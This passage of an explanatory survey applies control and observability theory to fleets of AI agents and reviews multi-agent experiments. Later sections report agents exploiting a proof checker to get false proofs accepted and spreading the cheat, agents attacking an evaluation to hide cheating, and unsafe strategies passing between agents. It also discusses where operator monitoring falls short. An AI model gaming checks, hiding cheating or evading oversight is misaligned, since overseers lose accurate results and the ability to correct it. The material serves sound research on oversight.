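The columns of $B$ show the immediate effect of a push, those of $AB$ show its effect one step later, and so on. Because the operator can push at any step and by any amount, the network can reach any combination of these columns from rest. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. If the rank is $n$, the operator can move the network to any state. If it is lower, the operator can't reach some states, however hard or long they push, because higher powers of $A$ add no new directions.

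The test for observability stacks $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ into one matrix. The rows of $C$ give the present state's contribution to the current measurements, and those of $CA$ give its contribution to the next ones. If the stacked matrix has rank $n$, an operator who knows $A$, $B$, $C$ and the inputs can work out the state of every agent from $n$ successive measurements.

### Three robots

Suppose three delivery robots adjust their speeds, and let $x_i$ be how many kilometres an hour robot $i$ drives above its normal speed. The operator can adjust only robot 1, so $x_1(t+1)=x_1(t)+u(t)$. At every step, robots 2 and 3 each move halfway towards robot 1's present speed. Then

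$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad [B\;AB\;A^2B]=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&\tfrac12&\tfrac34\\0&\tfrac12&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last two rows are identical, so the rank is 2. The operator can choose one speed for robot 1 and another for both copiers, but cannot give the copiers different speeds. If the copiers start at different speeds, the gap between them halves at every step whatever the operator does. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015), a review, illustrates the test with a similar network whose state is confined to a plane in three-dimensional space.

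Measuring robot 1 alone gives $C=(1\;0\;0)$. The rows $CA$ and $CA^2$ both equal $C$, so the rank is 1. Robot 1's speed doesn't depend on the copiers, so its log contains no information about their speeds. The operator can predict from the model that both will end up close to robot 1's speed, but could never tell from the log that one of them had stopped copying.

If robot 3 instead moves only a quarter of the way at each step, the last row of the control matrix becomes $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac7{16})$ and the rank rises to 3. It barely does so, because the determinant, which would be zero at a lower rank, is only $1/32$. If all three robots start at normal speed and the operator wants robot 2 to be 1 km/h faster after three steps, with the other two back at normal, the inputs must be $-8$, $+14$ and $-6$. Robot 1 has to drive 8 km/h below normal and then 6 km/h above it to speed robot 2 up by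 1 km/h. One step later, robot 2 is only 0.5 km/h above normal. No input could have held it at 1 km/h above normal while robot 3 stayed at normal, because robot 1 would have had to drive at both speeds at once.

The inputs can be smaller if the operator has more time. Their squares add up to 296 over three steps, but can add up to as little as about 4.7 if the number of steps is unlimited. Moving all three robots together takes much smaller inputs. A hundred increases of 0.01 km/h bring them all close to 1 km/h above normal soon afterwards, and the squares of those inputs add up to 0.01.

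Observation has the same weakness. Suppose the operator can measure only the sum of the copiers' speeds. If both move halfway, the operator can never tell from the sum which one is faster. If they copy at different rates and the operator leaves robot 1 alone, the operator can calculate all three speeds from three successive sums. Robot 2's speed at the start, for example, is $7.5\,y(0)-19\,y(1)+12\,y(2)$. But an error of 0.1 km/h in the second sum changes this estimate by 1.9 km/h, which is more than most of the differences an operator would be looking for.

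With 1,000 copiers that all move halfway, the rank is still 2 out of 1,001. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Controllability and observability of linear multi-agent systems over matrix-weighted signed networks*, treat the general case by sorting agents into groups so that every member of a group receives the same total influence from each group. Under their conditions, inputs that arrive through leaders outside a group cannot steer its members apart. Copies of one model that read the same shared store nearly form such a group. This helps an operator who wants to correct all of them at once, but if only one copy has picked up a bad habit, the operator needs a way to reach that copy directly.

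### How many agents an operator has to reach

Operators may know which agents are connected without knowing how strongly. They can still test for structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in the 1970s, because it depends only on the map of connections. If some set of connection strengths gives Kalman's matrix full rank, almost every set does. A network fails the test if no input can reach some agent, even indirectly, or if some group of agents is influenced by fewer sources in total than it has members, as the two copiers are.

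In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási found an efficient way to calculate the smallest number of inputs needed to control a network. Their method is to select as many links as possible without any two starting at the same agent or ending at the same agent. Any agent that no selected link points to is a driver node and needs its own input. In a chain of ten agents, each copying the one before, all nine links can be selected and only the first agent is a driver. If nine agents all copy one hub, only one link can be selected, so nine of the ten agents, including the hub, are drivers.

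According to Liu and Barabási, the share of driver nodes in a large random network is roughly $e^{-\langle k\rangle/2}$, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of links per agent, counting both directions. With an average of ten links, less than 1% of agents are driver nodes. In networks with the most extreme hubs, almost every agent is a driver node. So the hubs that help a behaviour spread also make it harder to steer agents separately, because so many agents are influenced by the same hub.

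Liu, Slotine and Barabási published a matching result for observation in 2013. In any set of agents that influence one another but no agent outside the set, the operator must measure at least one member. Each copying robot is such a set by itself, so the operator needs a sensor on both, and those two sensors also reveal robot 1's speed. In a population of AI agents, the ones to watch would be those that read but never write, because a log of everything written to a shared store cannot show whether they have adopted any of it.

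In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected that the count of driver nodes assumes a node's state stays the same unless a neighbour changes it, whereas animals die, molecules decay and neurons return to rest. They gave every node some behaviour of its own, which counts as a link from the node to itself in the link-selecting procedure. Every node then has a selected link, so a single input is enough for any network, provided that it feeds into enough nodes to reach all the others. They called this mathematically true but "neither reasonable nor practical", and took it as a sign that the test is testing for the wrong thing, since almost every system passes.

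Both sides' results depend on how alike the nodes are. Liu and Barabási point out that if all nodes behave identically on their own, the network needs as many drivers as it would if the nodes had no behaviour of their own. In the robot example, the operator needs a second input when both copiers keep half of their own speed, but one input is enough when one keeps half and the other three quarters. Exact equality is normal in a fleet of identical copies, at least until their experience makes them differ, but structural theorems treat it as a coincidence that a tiny change would remove.

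The role of hubs also depends on whether agents send the same thing to all their contacts. The 2011 result gives each agent one state that affects all its contacts, which resembles posting to a public board. In that model, driver nodes tend not to be hubs. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) puts the states on the links instead, so an agent can send something different to each contact, which resembles writing separate messages to colleagues. Networks with hubs then become easier to control, and hubs with many outgoing links are good places to apply an input.

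### When steering costs too much

The rank of Kalman's matrix is the same for almost all connection strengths, so it cannot distinguish a network that is easy to steer from one that is barely steerable. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) argues instead for measuring how difficult a network is to steer. The usual measure is control energy, the sum of the squared inputs, which was 296 in the three-step manoeuvre above. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that controlling networks with the smallest possible set of driver nodes often required "unbearable" energy, even though the theory guaranteed full control.

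*Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) reports that the energy needed to steer a network in the hardest direction falls exponentially as the number of driver nodes grows. If the operator drives every node, that energy grows more slowly than the size of the network. The uncertainty of observations likewise depends strongly on how many nodes the operator measures. Cowan and colleagues add that reaching a state is easier than staying there. An operator can hold no more quantities at chosen values than there are independent inputs.

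Delay also reduces control. *Characterizing Controllability and Observability for Systems with Locality, Communication, and Actuation Constraints* (Conger, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures controllability as the volume of states that one unit of input can reach. In its numerical examples, which include a model of a power grid, this volume shrinks gradually as the controller takes longer to react. Restricting each controller to information from its neighbourhood can leave controllability unchanged, and the paper gives a rank condition that guarantees this. If something similar held for AI agents, an operator would gain more from a supervisor that reacts quickly within each team than from a central one that reads complete logs the next morning.

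### Steering a learner through play

So far the agents have followed fixed rules for copying. A learner instead changes its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, so anyone who affects those rewards can affect what it learns. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) ask when one player can steer another just by choosing its own moves.

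Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) is a family of learning rules in which the learner keeps a score for each action. It adds to each score the payoff that action would have received against the opponent's play, and then plays the higher-scoring actions more often. If $y$ is the list of scores, the learner's action probabilities $x$ maximise $\langle x,y\rangle-h(x)$, the average score minus a penalty $h$ that stops the learner from putting all the probability on the highest-scoring action. In a common version, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is that action's score. The learner takes the payoffs as given and does not account for the fact that the other player may be responding to it.

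Let $R$ be the table of the learner's payoffs and $u$ the probabilities with which the controller plays its own actions. Then the scores change as

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=Ru.$$

The controller can steer the learner from any mixture of its $n$ actions to any other, as long as both mixtures give every action some probability, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The controller has a neutralizing strategy that uses all of its own actions. Against such a strategy every action earns the learner the same, so its behaviour stops changing.
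- The matrix $R$ has rank $n-1$ after one subtracts from each column that column's average. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so only $n-1$ differences matter, and the controller must be able to shift all of them.

The controller can push the scores in every direction by starting from the neutralizing strategy and playing any of its actions slightly more or slightly less. Without that strategy, some combination of the scores can move only one way. Together, the two conditions also require the controller to have at least as many actions as the learner.

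Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss $-1$, and the learner starts by playing each action a third of the time. If the controller does the same, nothing changes. To teach the learner to favour paper, the controller can play rock half the time, paper a third and scissors a sixth. Per unit of time, the learner's score for paper then rises by $1/3$ and its scores for rock and scissors fall by $1/6$, so paper gains $1/2$ on each of the others. After $2\ln 3\approx 2.2$ units, the learner in the $e^y$ version plays rock 20%, paper 60% and scissors 20% of the time, and the controller is losing an average of 0.13 points a round. If the controller then returns to playing evenly, the learner keeps playing this mix.

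A small change in the payoffs spoils this. Zhang, Du and Dong let the learner earn 3 when both players choose scissors. The rank is still 2, but the only neutralizing strategy is now to play rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, with no paper. In the learner's scores, the sum of paper's lead over rock and scissors' lead over rock rises when the controller plays paper and stays the same when it plays rock or scissors. The controller can therefore never lower this sum after raising it too far, which would be a serious problem for an operator who planned to steer by trial and error.

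With several learners, the paper gives two conditions, either of which guarantees control, though neither is necessary. The more direct one requires a single strategy, again using all the controller's actions, that makes every learner indifferent between its own actions whatever the others are doing. Combinations of the controller's moves must also be able to push the learners in every direction. These include back-and-forth manoeuvres like those that move a car sideways into a parking space although its wheels don't point that way. In one example, the controller can push independently in only two directions, yet it steers three learners with two actions each. Instead of indifference, the other condition requires that the learners keep returning to where they were when the controller plays all its actions equally often, as two players of matching pennies do under this kind of learning.

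These learners do not copy policies or share experience, so the theorems cover only the part of collective learning in which agents affect one another through their payoffs. Any participant that knows the learning rule, not just the operator, can be the controller, and Zhang, Du and Dong mention manipulating rival pricing algorithms as a possible use. Under the $e^y$ rule, a controller can make an unwanted action arbitrarily rare but cannot bring its probability to zero in finite time.

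### Steering by payment

Someone who controls the rewards can do more. In Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, a mediator watches a repeated game and can add payments to what the players earn. The paper assumes that the players' average regret approaches zero over time, which is a much weaker assumption than an exact learning rule. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout.

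The mediator wants to move the players to a chosen equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone or a stag together. Hunting hares is an equilibrium, and so is hunting the stag, which is better for both. The mediator promises to compensate a hunter who hunts the stag while the other hunts hares, and adds a small bonus for hunting the stag. Each hunter then does better by hunting the stag, whatever the other does. Once both do so, the mediator owes no compensation and pays only the bonus.

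No fixed total budget is enough to steer the players if the game goes on for long enough, but the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. If the mediator sees the players' whole strategies, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the moves that players made. The guaranteed rate is then $T^{-1/8}$, so halving takes 256 times as many rounds, and the largest payment in a single round has to grow with the length of the game. Operators who rely on logs are in this second position, because logs record what agents did but not what they would have done in other situations.

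Steering learners through play has different limits from steering them through payments. Zhang, Du and Dong's controller can bring a learner to mixtures that are not equilibria, but it must know the learning rule and keep playing the neutralizing strategy to hold the learner there. A mediator with an unlimited budget could pay players to do anything, equilibrium or not. Payments that shrink towards zero work for equilibria because players have little reason to leave one. With either kind of payment, the mediator needs control over what the agents earn. A company that trains its own agents has this control during training, but it may have none over agents from other companies that use its network.

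### Changing the game for a whole population

An operator of thousands of agents could change the incentives they all face instead of working on each one. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) studies this approach with a branch of game theory for large populations of interchangeable players, in which each player responds to the population as a whole. The paper models the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. In the model, agents have already obtained answers by cheating and can attack to make those answers look legitimate.

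Let $\pi$ be the agents' belief, as a probability, that the grader checks how they got an answer. Let $\psi$ be the rate at which an attacker expects to be able to fix its own record, $c$ the value it puts on helping to find a fix for everyone, which grows with the number of agents present, and $\eta$ the risk it sees of being shut down. An attack is worthwhile when

$$\pi(\psi+c)>(1-\pi)\eta.$$

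An agent can gain from changing the record only if the grader checks. Otherwise it already has its score, and attacking can only lose it. No agent attacks unless $\pi$ exceeds the threshold $\eta/(\eta+\psi+c_{\max})$, where $c_{\max}$ is the value of $c$ when the population is at its largest. With $\eta=1$, $\psi=1$ and $c_{\max}=2$, a belief of just over 25% can be enough to start an attack. If the operator makes the record so hard to alter that $\psi$ and $c_{\max}$ both fall to 0.1, the threshold rises to 83%. If nobody can alter the record and attacking carries some risk, no agent attacks at any belief short of certainty.

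This works even if the operator doesn't know what the agents believe or how much they care about one another. Graber admits that the result is nearly true by definition, because agents in the model attack only to alter the record. An operator would also have to identify the harmful act and its motive in advance. Nobody measured $\pi$, and the basic model missed several features of the real attack. Even the extended versions assume the discoveries by a few leading agents that set off the attack and don't explain them.

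In Graber's final account, most agents joined within a day because each responded to the same public discoveries, not because each new attacker encouraged others. A rapid rise in adoption therefore doesn't by itself show that a behaviour is spreading from agent to agent, or that cutting the links between agents would stop it.

### Training agents to be easier to read

An operator can also try to make the agents themselves more observable. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) simulated an aircraft that had to stay close to a point on the ground. An observer saw only its steering commands and had to work out its position and velocity. The aircraft does the task best by flying a tight circle around the point, but the command is then the same everywhere on the circle, which is close to the worst case for the observer.

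They therefore trained a second policy with an extra reward that rose with the accuracy of the observer's estimate. In 14,500 simulated flights per policy, the observer's typical position error at the end of a flight fell by a factor of about four. The error was under 10 metres in about 90% of flights, compared with 60% for the ordinary policy. Much of the difference came from flights in which the observer lost track of the aircraft, which happened in 31.8% of flights with the ordinary policy. Without those flights, the median error still fell from 3.85 to 1.29 metres. The reward for staying near the target fell only slightly, from 80.1 to 79.1 (1.2%) at the 80th percentile.

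In the flight the paper shows in detail, the path under the new policy was also a rough circle, but its centre was slightly to one side of the target. The commands at any single moment were not enough to determine the full state, but about 50 seconds of commands, or roughly two laps, were enough.

The observer had to know the aircraft's dynamics and its exact policy, because it compared each command with the one the policy would have given at the estimated position. In a population that keeps learning, every update would make such an observer out of date. An operator could send it each new version of the weights, but not a change an agent had picked up from a note the operator didn't know about. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird also leave open how much a human observer would gain, since people don't make estimates the way their program does.

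### What operators of language-model agents lack

Liu and Barabási write that to predict and control a network, an engineer needs an accurate map of its connections, the rule by which its parts affect one another, and the numbers in that rule. They add that for most complex systems at least one of these is missing. For language-model agents, all three usually are. No one has an equation for how a model's behaviour changes when it reads another agent's note, and an equation measured today might not hold tomorrow. In the three-robot example, suppose robot 2 learns to move 60% of the way towards robot 1 instead of 50%. The inputs $-8$, $+14$ and $-6$ then leave robot 2 at 1.68 km/h above normal instead of the intended 1.

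The network changes too. Zhao and colleagues extend their results to networks that switch between different sets of connections, but the operator has to know those sets, and agents that can write files may turn any file into a new connection. The state is also enormous. In large networks, Kalman's test becomes numerically unreliable even when each agent's state is a single number, and an AI agent's state includes its weights and everything it has written down. A 100-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{400}$ possible versions.

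Engineers use linear tests on nonlinear systems, such as a stick balanced on a palm, by considering only small departures from a steady state. An operator might be able to do the same for one measured habit, such as how often agents skip a required check, while the population is otherwise stable. But this would not cover a new skill that changes many habits at once.

These operators can often write directly to every agent they run, whereas the engineer in the examples can adjust only robot 1. An operator who can overwrite every set of weights and every store can control the fleet, and no rank test is needed to show it. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* found that control takes a manageable amount of energy in this case. But the operator needs a complete list of the places where agents keep what they have learned. If one agent has saved an old note in a store that is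 not on the list, the others can pick it up again after the reset.

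## Experiments in which agents share what they learn on purpose

In theory, sharing saves time when agents face similar tasks and make different mistakes. Experiments can show whether real agents meet these conditions only if researchers compare agents that share with agents that have the same resources but don't share.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem in a day. If 100 such agents work separately and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. So if 100 agents that talk to one another have a 63% chance, they have gained nothing from talking. Talking also uses tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If each agent uses a fifth of its tokens on the others' messages, the group does 80 agents' worth of work. It then breaks even only if the messages raise the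 chance that a full day's work solves the problem from 1% to about 1.25%.

Sharing can help much more when a problem has parts. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each of them in a day. One agent has a 0.1% chance of finding all three that day, and if 100 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. If the agents pool their lemmas, the chance that they find all three between them is above 99.9%, and the only extra work is reading and checking. This assumes that they can find the lemmas in any order and can tell a correct one from a wrong one.

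### Choosing whose policy to borrow

Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, tested an algorithm called MOSAIC. Each agent learns a different task and decides for itself which of the other agents' policies to use. All the agents have the same neural network, whose weights never change. An agent's policy is a mask, a list of scores that switches parts of this network on (above zero) or off. Training changes only the scores, so a mask from one agent also works in another. Sharing has five steps:

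1. The agent describes its task. It takes 128 records of what it observed, what it did and what reward it got, and finds the cheapest way to match them to 50 reference points that are the same for every agent. The result is a list of numbers, and similar tasks should give similar lists.
2. It broadcasts this list and its current reward. The other agents reply with theirs.
3. It selects the agents whose lists have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own (1 means that two lists point in the same direction) and whose reward is higher than its own.
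4. It requests their masks and combines them with its own.
5. It continues to practise. Training adjusts its own mask and the weight of each mask in the mixture, but leaves the borrowed masks as they are. Before the next exchange, the agent merges everything into a single mask.

If $\phi_0$ is the agent's own mask and $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ are the borrowed ones, the combined mask is

$$g\Bigl(\beta_0\phi_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\phi_k\Bigr),\qquad \beta_0=\tfrac12+\tfrac12 r,\quad \beta_k=\frac{1-r}{2K}\ \text{ at the start},$$

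where $g$ switches on the parts with a total above zero, and $r$ is the agent's own reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that has earned nothing gives half the weight to the others. At $r=0.8$ it gives them only a tenth.

The largest gain came on 28 tasks in which agents had to find their way through a branching tree of images. Each of four sets of images had seven trees of increasing depth, and agents earned a reward only at the end. In the deepest trees, the probability of a reward could be as low as one in 130 million. The agents failed on 18 of the 28 tasks on average when communication was switched off, but on only two when they shared. Isolated agents solved only the trees at the two shallowest depths and some at the third. Agents that shared solved the shallow trees first, and their policies then helped others with deeper ones.

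Both groups had the same number of training iterations, so the sharing agents had no more practice, though they needed extra computing to compare tasks and combine masks. But each isolated agent had to start at its own depth. A single agent given all seven agents' practice time might also have reached the deepest level by working through the seven depths in order. So the experiment shows that sharing can provide a sequence of easier tasks, but not that sharing is the only way to get one.

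Sharing helped much less on 14 grid-crossing tasks. The agents that shared were slightly slower at first than the isolated agents, taking 55 iterations rather than 46 to reach 25% of the maximum score, and 90 rather than 87 to reach 50%. They reached 75% much sooner, after 119 iterations rather than 291, but the final scores were close, at 11.67 with sharing and 10.78 without. Sharing probably added little at first because isolated agents could learn most of these tasks on their own. A single central model trained on all the tasks reached 50% after 24 iterations but finished lower, at 8.83.

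Agents did better when they were selective. On the tree tasks, the total score fell from 26.0 to 20.1 when agents ignored task similarity. When they ignored reward, they finished at 25.6 but took about twice as long to reach the halfway mark. Nath and colleagues included the reward check because badly trained agents can appear to have similar tasks when they don't. When borrowed masks always received half of the weight, performance dropped sharply after exchanges and then recovered.

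Nath and colleagues say that an operator can trace a combined policy to its sources, which is true while the masks are separate, since the weights show how much each one counts. Once an agent has merged the masks, the operator needs a saved record of the weights from every exchange, because if agent C borrows a mask from B that contains part of A's policy, C's own record lists only B.

### One agent that rewrites everyone's skills

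Unlike MOSAIC, the Alibaba system SkillClaw, which rewrites and tests written skills each night, depends on a central learner. It records each session in full, including error messages and intermediate steps, because a wrong file format or a skipped check may not show in the final answer. It then groups the sessions by the skill the agents used. An agent called the evolver works through one group at a time and can rewrite the skill or leave it unchanged. The evolver uses the successful sessions to decide which parts to keep. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group, in which the evolver looks for procedures worth writing down.

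Ma and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for four kinds of task:

| Task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 34.55 | 34.55 | 34.55 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |

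The nightly logs make some of these gains doubtful. The three increases on Day 2 each followed a new skill: a stricter procedure for summarising workplace messages, a check that an input file exists, and a check of the working folder. But the search score rose on Day 4, and the safety score on Day 5, after nights on which no skill had changed. The system had retested the same skills and kept the higher score. Safety scores did not rise after any of the three nights on which the system accepted new safety skills. So 4.55 of the 11.82 points gained in search, and all 8 points in safety, may well be luck. Because the table carries the best result forward, its scores can rise by chance but cannot fall. For example, if a set of skills had a true score of 25 and test results typically varied by 4 points either way, the best of six tests would be about 30 on average.

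The comparison with Day 1 also combines several changes. Revising the skills and sharing them between users may each have helped, and the nightly rewriting and testing used computing that the Day 1 agents did not have. To separate these effects, Ma and colleagues would have needed a group in which the system used the same amount of computing to improve each user's skills separately.

In a smaller test on three custom requests, one round of revision raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as where to put the file. The score for interpreting deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Written skills seem to work best when the agent lacks a fact that can be stated in a sentence.

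A central evolver gives the operator one place to see what the agents might learn. Over the six nights it proposed new skill text 19 times across the four kinds of task, and the system accepted six of the proposals. The logs record each proposed change and whether it was accepted, and without them nobody could tell that two of the gains followed no change. But the same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, rewrote the skills and judged the results, so an error typical of that model could pass all three stages and reach every user the next morning. In MOSAIC, a faulty mask goes only to agents with similar tasks and lower rewards, although they may pass it on. Version control can undo a bad central update, but only after somebody notices it.

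### Research groups that outpace their reviewers

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area, a collection of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The areas ranged from one topic in quantum algorithms to the whole field of mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). The agents chose problems, kept notes and proofs in a repository, and later wrote papers from them.

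The instructions deliberately limited sharing during review. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and agents running one company's model checked work by agents running another's. A reviewer that has followed the original reasoning is more likely to accept its mistakes. Even separate reviewers may be less independent than they look. The paper cites a test in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent votes.

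Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and eight proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. This came to about 1,700 pages. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month, though the same use at metered prices would have cost more than 15,000 dollars in the first four weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not checked most of the material and estimated that a full review would take months, but they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

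This shows how much such a group can produce, but not how much sharing contributed, because no group of agents worked separately with the same papers and computing. The authors compare the results only with their own earlier tools, in which a person directed every step. Those tools produced nothing similar, but the models had also improved in the meantime.

The agents wrote everything down in files that people could read, but within the first day of one run they had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. Even a complete record is of limited use for observing agents if operators don't have time to read it.

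### When the shared library contains a cheat

In mathematics, a program can check proofs as fast as agents write them, but an experiment at Google DeepMind showed how this checking can fail. Clark describes the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), in *Import AI 472*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research. The researchers gave 71 problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library where they could all read the source file of each accepted solution. The researchers instructed them not to bypass the checker.

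In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. Others saw its solutions in the library, and later heard about the method through messages. In the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the shortcut was in a definition. The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but not that those definitions mean what mathematicians intend. The rate of accepted solutions almost doubled, so on a chart the group would have seemed to be learning fast.

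Of the 100 agents, 14 cheated. Nine used the exploit without hesitation, and five used it after first holding back. Some of these five had concluded from the accepted files that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Competition also put pressure on them, because solved problems disappeared from the list and honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Another 24 agents refused to use the exploit and objected to it by warning others, reporting the fault or proposing repairs, and one of them stopped proving theorems in protest. The remaining 62 never noticed the exploit, because the problems ran out so quickly. Nobody knows how many of them would have used it if there had been more problems.

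Fourteen agents were enough to fill almost half of the results with false proofs, so the number of adopters was a poor guide to the damage. It is also unclear how much the library helped with the 37 real solutions, because every agent could use it and there was no comparison group without it.

Clark suggests that operators give agents communication channels and monitor them. The agents here had such channels, and about a quarter of them raised the alarm, but nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. The objectors also had no way to remove a false proof or formally challenge it. A person who checked the reports once an hour might have seen them only after the last problem was gone.

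### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

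noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which summarises OpenAI's account, says that OpenAI split the agents into groups and that they could communicate within each group. They could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on this problem, or about 270 per agent and three per agent each hour. (Quanta Magazine's total of almost 5 million presumably includes other problems.) Gusev and Bernal Neira put the output at about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message, so the agents apparently spent most of their effort on their own work and reported to one another occasionally.

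Little is publicly known about what those messages contained. OpenAI has published the proof and its Lean version, but they contain the finished argument, not the partial results and dead ends that led to it. The number of messages doesn't show whether agents combined lemmas from many sources or a few agents did most of the useful work. There is also no comparison with 10,000 agents that could not communicate, or with 1,000 that could. OpenAI used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, but that was a different problem, so the two runs don't show how group size affects the time needed.

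The 88 hours also exclude earlier human work. The agents relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours of progress by other researchers, who dispute how much its agents owed to them. The run is good evidence that a large group can finish a difficult proof in days once a promising approach exists, but much weaker evidence of how long the group would take to find such an approach.

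### Counting the tokens

Of the experiments above, only MOSAIC gave sharing and isolated agents the same amount of practice. SkillClaw's baseline was its starting point, before any of the nightly computing, and the three research groups had no comparison group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to a fair test for language-model agents, because it counts the tokens used by both groups it compares.

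Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the sharing group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The sharing group found about three times as many flaws per token.

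However, about half of the sharing group's findings came from outside the core directories, where the independent agents were required to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. (Dividing its rounded totals gives roughly 5 findings per million tokens for the sharing group and 3 for the independent agents.) Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search, which Anthropic could also have given to agents working alone.

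The sharing agents built their own tools and began to specialise, and Anthropic expects this kind of cooperation to outperform agents searching separately in future. But the sharing agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate. If they had been getting steadily better by learning from one another, the rate should have risen, unless the remaining flaws were getting harder to find.

Sharing is harder when agents have to build on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a computer game in 12 hours, with a forum and a common code repository. With two older models, the proportion of code changes that agents merged fell sharply as the groups grew. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged often while also sharing a good deal of code, but all the groups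 produced bad games.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, although they could have told one another about them. The 63% calculated above for 100 separate agents assumes independent errors, so the figure would be lower for copies like these. Copies could gain a lot from sharing if they used it to divide up the work, but these agents mostly did not use it that way.

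Agents may also fail to share the facts that matter most. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that showed the other to be better were divided among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. In similar experiments with people, groups tended to rely on what everyone already knew, and members either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't insist on it.

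## Experiments on unwanted spread and on ways to steer it

Agents that can share useful results can also share cheats, as some of Google DeepMind's theorem-proving agents did. Researchers studying this spread usually have to plant the unwanted behaviour themselves, because agents seldom produce it on demand. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens after such behaviour appears than of how often it appears.

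### Taking over unsafe work

An agent that would not start something harmful may still continue it if another agent has started it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, uses this difference to explain how a whole group of agents can come to behave unsafely. It describes three processes. In mutation, an agent starts an unsafe strategy that it did not get from another agent. In contagion, a second agent receives the strategy and acts on it. In recovery, an affected agent stops, either because it corrects itself or because an operator isolates or resets it. The models' weights stay the same throughout, and only the agents' working contexts change.

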